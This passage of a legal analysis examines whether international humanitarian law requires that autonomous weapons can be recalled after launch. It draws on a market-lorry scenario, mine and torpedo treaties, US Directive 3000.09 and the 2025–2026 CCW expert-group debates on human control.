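Bruun and colleagues heard two views on this gap at a workshop for 27 legal experts in Stockholm in November 2022. Some argued that states developing autonomous weapons must preserve their users' ability to cancel an attack. Others said that a fail-safe is only something for commanders to consider when choosing a weapon, so a weapon without one isn't unlawful in itself. The wording of Article 57(2) favours the second view, because it governs attacks, and an engineer designing a missile isn't yet planning an attack.

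### A lorry beside a market

Suppose an enemy lorry carrying rockets stops in a street beside a busy market. The commander has a GPS-guided bomb, a laser-guided bomb and a loitering munition that can either be controlled by an operator or find and attack targets by itself. A drone is filming the street. Somebody walks into the street every two minutes on average, and the commander will attack only when it is empty.

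Suppose also that either bomb takes a minute to fall. The crew can steer the laser-guided bomb until five seconds before impact, and the operator can break off the loitering munition's dive until three seconds before. If people arrive at random, the chance that somebody arrives in the last *t* seconds is 1 − exp(−*t*/120).

| Weapon | Time beyond recall | Chance that somebody arrives in that time |
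|---|---|---|
| GPS-guided bomb | 60 seconds | 39% |
| Laser-guided bomb | 5 seconds | 4% |
| Loitering munition with an operator | 3 seconds | 2.5% |

On these figures, the commander shouldn't use the GPS-guided bomb if either of the other weapons will do. But the table understates the risk of the laser-guided bomb because it assumes that the crew notice everyone who arrives. If they miss one person in five, the risk rises to about 12%. The crew also need somewhere safe to divert the bomb. The British pilot who spared civilians in 2009 had an empty field nearby, but in a town the only alternative to the street may be a row of houses. A loitering munition doesn't need such a place because it can pull up and try again.

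The size of the explosion also matters. The ICRC (2020) warned that using a weapon with a large blast relative to its target in a populated area risks breaking the law, even if the weapon is precision-guided. A loitering munition with a small warhead might kill nobody in the market, while a large bomb could kill people there even if the street stayed empty. So the commander should probably use the loitering munition under an operator's control, if its warhead can destroy the lorry.

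If the enemy jams the operator's link, the same aircraft becomes the worst choice. Without an operator, it might attack any lorry of roughly the right shape, including one carrying a trader's goods to market. The ICRC regards it as an indiscriminate attack to activate an autonomous weapon against a type of military vehicle where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The commander would have to use the laser-guided bomb instead, or the GPS-guided one if cloud hides the laser spot.

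Before accepting a 39% risk, the commander must consider attacking at a different time. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) covers methods as well as weapons, and Quéguiner notes that in 2003 American forces tried to bomb Iraqi cities at night, when people had left the streets. If, at three in the morning, somebody passes the lorry only once every two hours, the chance that someone arrives while the GPS-guided bomb is falling is 0.8%, which is lower than the laser-guided bomb's risk at midday. Waiting may protect civilians better than being able to intervene, although it won't help people asleep in flats above the stalls.

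Waiting isn't feasible if the rockets are about to hit a town. The commander must then decide whether the expected harm from the best available weapon would be excessive. If so, the attack is unlawful, even though the commander has no better weapon.

### What can make up for having no means of intervening?

An army sometimes has no suitable weapon that it can stop after launch. The ICRC wants users of autonomous weapons to limit where, when and against what the weapons can strike, so that the users can judge every possible strike before launch.

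| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Strikes in places nobody has checked | Civilians who enter the area after the check |
| Duration | Strikes based on old information | Changes before time runs out |
| Number of strikes | Repetition of a mistake | The first mistake |
| Target type | Strikes on things that are military only while soldiers use them, such as borrowed lorries | Lookalikes, and civilians beside a real target |
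| Absence of civilians | Most harm to civilians | Late arrivals, poor information and soldiers trying to surrender |
| Self-deactivation | Strikes after the mission has ended | Strikes before then, and failure of the mechanism |

If a commander activates the radar-seeking weapon at noon over a circular district twenty kilometres across and it searches until six, it covers about 314 square kilometres for six hours. If the commander knows roughly where the radar truck is, the weapon could instead search a circle two kilometres across for fifteen minutes, which would reduce the product of area and time by a factor of 2,400.

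The danger would fall by much less, because the bus might be in that small circle. But a drone could survey the whole circle just before launch, and little would have time to change afterwards. Neither would be true of the original district. Limits on area and duration help mainly by letting people know enough before launch, so a commander who sets tight limits but doesn't look gains much less from them.

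Some limits do little on their own. A cap of one strike doesn't help the people on the bus, since the first strike kills them. Restricting the weapon to military radars doesn't help them either, because the radar beside the bus is military. That restriction does protect people whose property resembles a target, such as a farmer with a lorry like the army's. According to Bruun and colleagues, most of the states and experts they covered seem to find autonomous attacks less problematic when the targets are objects that are military by nature. One workshop participant thought it mattered more whether sensors can recognise the target. These criteria can conflict, since a tank is always military but may be hard for a sensor to recognise under a tarpaulin.

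The strongest of these limits is to use the weapon only where there are no civilians. Several states and workshop participants suggested confining autonomous weapons to uncluttered places, such as parts of the sea, the air or the countryside. Soldiers can sometimes make a place safer, for example by fencing it off. But this limit restricts armies the most, because it rules out nearly every attack in a town. Applying it to all autonomous weapons would go beyond Article 57, which allows attacks that may put civilians at some risk.

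Bruun and colleagues also report that workshop participants thought users should know, among other things, what the weapon could strike, what would trigger it, how its surroundings might affect it, how likely it is to make a mistake and when the user can still intervene. A user who can't intervene after launch needs to know the rest more thoroughly. For example, they shouldn't launch the weapon if they don't know what else in the district gives off a similar signal.

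### What states agreed about mines and torpedoes

States have negotiated rules of this kind before. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 deals mainly with automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. According to its preamble, states could not yet ban these mines and wanted to make peaceful shipping as safe as possible. In the text that the U.S. State Department publishes, Article 1 forbids:

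- laying unanchored mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them;
- laying anchored mines that don't become harmless as soon as they break loose;
- using torpedoes that don't become harmless after missing their target.

These rules don't require anyone to be able to call off an attack. An unanchored mine could sink a ferry fifty minutes after the people who laid it lost control of it, and their state would not have breached Article 1. Torpedoes must become harmless if they miss, but the convention doesn't require a means of stopping them on the way to the target. Anchored mines could stay dangerous much longer. States promised to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time and, if the mines were no longer under surveillance, to notify shipowners of the danger zones as soon as military needs allowed.

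The convention applies only if every state in the war is a party. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on its history, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war. The convention also effectively leaves out modern influence mines, which can explode without a ship touching them. The article concludes that the convention nevertheless influenced customary law on sea mines.

*Amended Protocol II* took effect in December 1998, and the United Nations' status page for the treaty, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, lists 107 parties. The treaty distinguishes self-destruction, in which a mechanism destroys the mine, from self-deactivation, in which the mine stops working because an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. Its requirements depend on the kind of mine and how soldiers lay it.

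| Mine | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|
| Anti-personnel, scattered from aircraft or by artillery | No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days |
| Anti-personnel, laid by hand | The same, unless soldiers mark, fence and monitor the area to keep civilians out and clear the mines before they abandon it |
| Anti-vehicle, scattered | Self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with self-deactivation as a back-up, "to the extent feasible" |
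| Anti-vehicle, laid by hand | No such device, but all feasible precautions |

If an aircraft scatters 1,000 anti-personnel mines, up to 100 may survive the first 30 days, but only one may still work after 120 days. So if 100 do survive, the back-up has to disable at least 99 of them.

An army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand can either guard the area or use mines that deactivate on a timer. This resembles the qualified supervision reading, which accepts self-deactivation in place of a supervisor. But the guards' job is to keep people out, and they can't stop a mine from exploding under a child who gets through the fence. If enemy action forces the army out of the area and makes guarding it impossible, the treaty excuses the army until it regains control. That supports excusing a commander when the enemy unexpectedly jams the link to a weapon.

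### Did these treaties create new duties?

One explanation for these rules is that no general duty covered weapons that nobody controls, so states had to create one. The timetables support this, because governments don't usually give themselves years to stop doing something they believe is already illegal. In 1907, states whose mines didn't meet the new standard promised to convert them "as soon as possible". The 1996 rules let states wait up to nine years before applying the self-destruction and self-deactivation requirements to mines they had already made.

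The clause on scattered anti-vehicle mines supports the same conclusion. A U.S. Congress report shows that the United States wanted self-destruct devices in all scattered mines. The conference required them in anti-vehicle mines only "to the extent feasible". China's delegate, Sha Zukang, then said that the clause didn't prohibit scattered anti-vehicle mines without an effective self-destruction mechanism, according to a United Nations record. These states are unlikely to have thought that Article 57 already required such devices.

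This weakens the ICRC's claim that autonomous weapons nobody can stop must have a self-destruct mechanism and a back-up. The ICRC's wording follows the anti-vehicle clause almost exactly but leaves out "to the extent feasible". The requirement may be a good rule for a new treaty, but as an account of existing law, it is stricter on autonomous weapons in general than states would accept in 1996 for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which are themselves simple autonomous weapons.

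The other explanation is that states already thought losing control of a weapon called for some remedy, and used the treaties to specify it. Quéguiner holds that treaties on particular weapons "merely apply" the precautions in Additional Protocol I. That can't be literally true of the 1907 convention, which is seventy years older than the Protocol, but the description fits much of *Amended Protocol II*. It repeats the bans on attacking civilians and on causing excessive harm, which nobody thinks were new in 1996. So a rule's presence in the treaty doesn't prove that it was new. Even states that used the nine-year delay had to minimise their use of the older anti-personnel mines as far as feasible.

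Both explanations are probably right about different parts of the rules. Nobody could work out from the word "feasible" that 10% of mines may survive for 30 days, so states had to negotiate the figures. But they negotiated within a general duty to protect civilians that already applied to mines. That duty also applies to a commander with an unlinked radar-seeking weapon, but there are no agreed figures for it. The commander has to decide how large an area and how many minutes are acceptable, and be able to justify that decision from what was known at launch.

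## Which reading do states follow?

Governments have said much more about human control over autonomous weapons than about the duty to cancel an attack. Only their statements about present law bear directly on what that duty means. An army may order its crews to supervise a weapon without believing that the law requires it, and a government may propose a treaty rule because it thinks the law doesn't yet contain one.

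### What Britain declared in 1998

The United Kingdom is one of the few states to have formally interpreted the cancellation clause. When it ratified Additional Protocol I in January 1998, it declared that the duty in Article 57(2)(b) extends only to people with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack".

The British declaration adds a limit that the drafters left out, applying the clause only to people who have both the authority to cancel an attack and a practical possibility of doing so. If a radar-seeking weapon has no data link, its commander has the authority to call off its dive but no practical possibility of doing so. On the British view, the commander therefore doesn't breach the clause when the weapon hits the truck beside the bus. A drone crew from another unit may see the bus, but it has no authority over the weapon, so the clause doesn't bind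 the crew either. The duty of constant care may still require the crew to pass on a warning.

These words fit the feasible-action reading. They are good evidence of the British view, because a state chooses such words carefully when it accepts a treaty. But they don't cover the commander's earlier decision to send the unlinked weapon, and the declaration came sixteen years before the diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons.

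### American policy and American law

The US Defense Department issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. An officer who thinks carefully about whether to activate a weapon could meet that standard without watching the weapon afterwards.

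Another rule in the directive comes closer to requiring that an attack be cancelled. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues. A radar-seeking weapon that had found nothing by its six o'clock deadline would have to stop or get operator input. So the Pentagon requires a kind of abort capability, but it is triggered when the weapon reaches its limits, not when civilians arrive near the target. A weapon that dives at three o'clock, with civilians nearby, is still within its limits. The rule resembles the self-deactivation that the qualified supervision reading accepts as a substitute for a supervisor.

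The directive also describes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator can stop before they do unacceptable damage. Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but some supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against missiles are exempt. The directive doesn't require supervision, since the officials may approve a weapon that has no supervisor.

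All this is national policy, which the Pentagon could tighten or relax without any change in international law. Paul Ney's 2019 speech as the Defense Department's general counsel is a better source for the American view of the law itself. He treated human control as a means of complying with IHL, not an end in itself. The American position is therefore the feasible-action reading, with stricter rules added as policy.

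### From the December 2025 draft to the final week

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that includes the 1996 landmine protocol. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch drafted "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. States left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

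Under the December 2025 draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states "should" ensure that lethal autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

The words "and/or" let a state choose a timer over an off switch, even where an off switch would be easy to fit. The ICRC's proposed treaty rule accepts mechanisms like timers only where human intervention isn't feasible. The draft is therefore a weak form of the qualified supervision reading, and the word "should" weakens it further. The draft is firmer that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines", but Trumbull accepts that too and still doesn't think the law requires supervision.

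In January 2026 one delegation wanted to go further and prohibit any system that doesn't allow for human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. But the text became less restrictive, and by July it no longer limited targets to those that are military by nature. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for this limit to be restored and gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. Someone would need to call off the attack on the bus, a problem that doesn't arise with a tank, so dropping the limit makes a means of intervening more important.

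### "Throughout the operation of the system"

The group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Part of its debate on human control survives in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript whose wording may be slightly off. Delegates proposed several versions of the key paragraphs:

| Proposed by | Operative words | Nearest reading |
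|---|---|---|
| Ireland | People must keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system" | Qualified supervision, though critics heard something stricter |
| Norway | People must keep that capacity, "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances" | Qualified supervision |
| China | Developers should build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed" | Feasible action |
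| Israel | Measures of control "can include, where appropriate" a list of examples | Feasible action |

Singapore thought Ireland's words implied constant human control, which is impossible when a weapon has only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. Finland said it shared the concerns of Singapore and Germany. It also made the argument from artillery, that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Finland wanted to delete the reference to the whole of the weapon's operation.

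Finland added that an autonomous weapon has an advantage here, because its onboard systems can abort "at any point of the authorized operation". This overstates the advantage, because a diving autonomous weapon also reaches a point when it can no longer turn away, and until then it can abort only for reasons that its sensors detect. But the remark shows that a party to Additional Protocol I treats a weapon's automatic abort as a real safeguard.

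Norway replied that nobody was asking for constant direct control. It argued that if the law requires people to make a judgement at some point, they must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. This is close to the weakest premise of the case for supervision, that people with a duty must not make themselves unable to perform it, and Norway presented it as following from existing law. Norway relied on the duty of constant care, not the cancellation clause. In its view, constant care requires reassessment when circumstances change, so a judgement made before activation is sometimes enough but not always.

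Pakistan agreed, and distinguished care from capacity. If the law requires only care, it said, a diligent commander has complied "whatever the system was capable of doing". Pakistan rejects this feasible-action reading but describes it accurately. Since Pakistan has never ratified Additional Protocol I, its view counts only towards customary law.

Israel, which isn't a party either, said that IHL doesn't require a human to decide whether each use is lawful. In its view, people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, settings and mission planning, "without implying continuous human supervision". Denmark found no explicit rule on human judgement and control in IHL, but thought that complying with the law always requires some human involvement.

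The British delegate said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army may need, and that Article 57 calls for judgements about expected harm, which armed forces implement through control measures. The ICRC's delegate said that France, Switzerland and Ireland had argued that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct human control of the weapon itself, and agreed with them. The ICRC said that people must instead control the weapon's effects in a specific attack.

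That distinction would explain why artillery is lawful, because gunners control a shell's effects by aiming it accurately at a place they know. It does not settle whether the radar-seeking weapon is lawful. A commander might control that weapon's effects by confining it to two kilometres and fifteen minutes, or might need a data link if the district is large and busy.

### An agreement that each side could read its own way

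The delegates also disagreed about whether the listed measures, including the ability to deactivate a weapon, would be compulsory. The ICRC said all of them were required. Canada said they were neither existing nor cumulative obligations. The chair suggested an introductory phrase that Norway called "quite clever" because it "neither states that the elements are mandatory nor that they are optional".

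Israel objected to "human judgement and control" because some readers might take it to mean continuing control over the weapon, so the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead. Norway disliked the change but was willing to accept it. The chair also proposed removing the number of engagements from the listed limits that users can set. Norway wanted it restored, because having to renew a weapon's authorisation after a few strikes is a practical way to keep the weapon in line with the commander's intent. Renewal would also give someone a chance to suspend the attack.

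The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and "without intervention by a human being operating the system", as quoted in Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Sari thinks this definition leaves important questions open, such as which parts of a sensor network belong to the weapon.

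According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record before the adoption that the definition depends on a weapon's capability, not on how its makers meant armies to use it. Harop would therefore seem to fall under the definition even when an operator picks its targets, because it can also pick them itself. The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the attackers have identified, such as a particular formation. That would probably exclude the CBU-105 from the definition when a crew drops it on a column of tanks they have chosen, but not a Harpy that may attack any radar of a certain type. The definition doesn't depend on whether anyone can stop the weapon.

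That evening Turkey listed its conditions for joining the consensus. In its view, the text created no legal obligations, accepting the word "must" did not mean conceding that the rules in question were customary law, and the references to control and human judgement did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

The group had also dropped a paragraph telling states not to make or acquire autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. According to another United Nations transcript, Cuba, Chile and New Zealand were among the states that regretted its removal. The paragraph would not have required any state to buy weapons with data links, because a weapon without one can be used lawfully somewhere. Still, it was the part of the text that dealt with what states acquire, where existing duties protect civilians least.

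### Russia, China and the states that want a treaty

Days later, diplomats met to prepare the convention's review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that meeting, shows that Russia saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions or restrictions. Russia called human control an important means of complying with IHL, but said that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. A state that takes this view can choose whether to supervise its weapons.

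China's position is harder to classify. At the expert group's last session, it called human control a core element of the text but wanted to keep the statement that human control doesn't mean constant control. It also objected to fixed limits on area and duration. It pointed out that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose contact with their operator.

In a 2018 paper for the same talks, China proposed to define lethal autonomous weapons by several features, including "impossibility for termination" once somebody has started the weapon. Under that definition, a state could exempt a weapon from a treaty by giving it an off switch. This would encourage states to fit off switches, but it wouldn't ensure that anybody knew when to use them.

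Many other states want a binding treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Austria told the preparatory meeting that humans "must always remain in control", which is close to the language of the strict reading, but it was calling for negotiations on a new protocol. France and Germany also favour negotiations. They were among the 42 states behind Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the group called the draft at the time a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. A government can support such a treaty without taking a view on what Article 57 already requires.

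The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented a mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that IHL already governs autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections.

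The delegates instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding until the draft is finished. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiations at once.

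The same month, the presidents of the United States and China discussed AI in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026). (The Trump administration calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence".) No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

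Even if Bessent's account is accurate, "involved" is a low standard. The officer who activates a Harpy is involved in the decision to use it, and so is the programmer who sets its target profile. An unwritten political understanding between two governments, only one of which is a party to Additional Protocol I, is almost no evidence of whether that officer must be able to call the weapon back three hours later.

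### Do states agree on what the duty requires?

Later practice can settle what a treaty means only if it shows that the parties agree, and they very nearly agree that constant direct human control isn't required. The governments that pressed hardest for human control in the expert group's final debate, such as Norway and Pakistan, said explicitly that they weren't asking for constant direct control. China wanted the text to say that such control wasn't required, and Turkey made this a condition of joining the consensus. Hardly any governments, therefore, visibly support the strict supervision reading as an account of present law.

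States have no such agreement about which of the other two readings is correct. Norway thinks people must sometimes be able to act on what they learn after activating a weapon, while Israel thinks measures taken beforehand can be enough. The expert group reached consensus partly by choosing ambiguous wording that both sides accept for opposite reasons, so its consensus doesn't show that they agree on what the law means. Austria warned the preparatory meeting about "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which also suggests that states don't share a single interpretation.

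The talks are also poor evidence of an agreed interpretation of Article 57. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey take part in them but aren't parties to Additional Protocol I. If the convention has 128 parties, as JURIST reports, at most 123 of the 175 states bound by the protocol belong to it, so at least 52 had no say in the consensus. Those that did take part were mostly negotiating a future instrument, and a delegate may accept a sentence in such a negotiation in return for something else.

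Customary law doesn't settle the question either. The most detailed national rules, those in US Directive 3000.09, are policy, and the US government denies that human control is a legal requirement in itself, so the rules aren't evidence of a legal duty.

None of this changes the core of the duty. Even under the British declaration, the narrowest of these statements, a person with the authority and practical ability to stop an unlawful attack must do so. The dispute is over what a commander must do before that point. If a Norwegian officer and an Israeli officer each sent a weapon with no communications link over a busy district for six hours, the Norwegian's legal adviser would have more reason to object, but neither adviser could cite an agreed rule that settled the matter.
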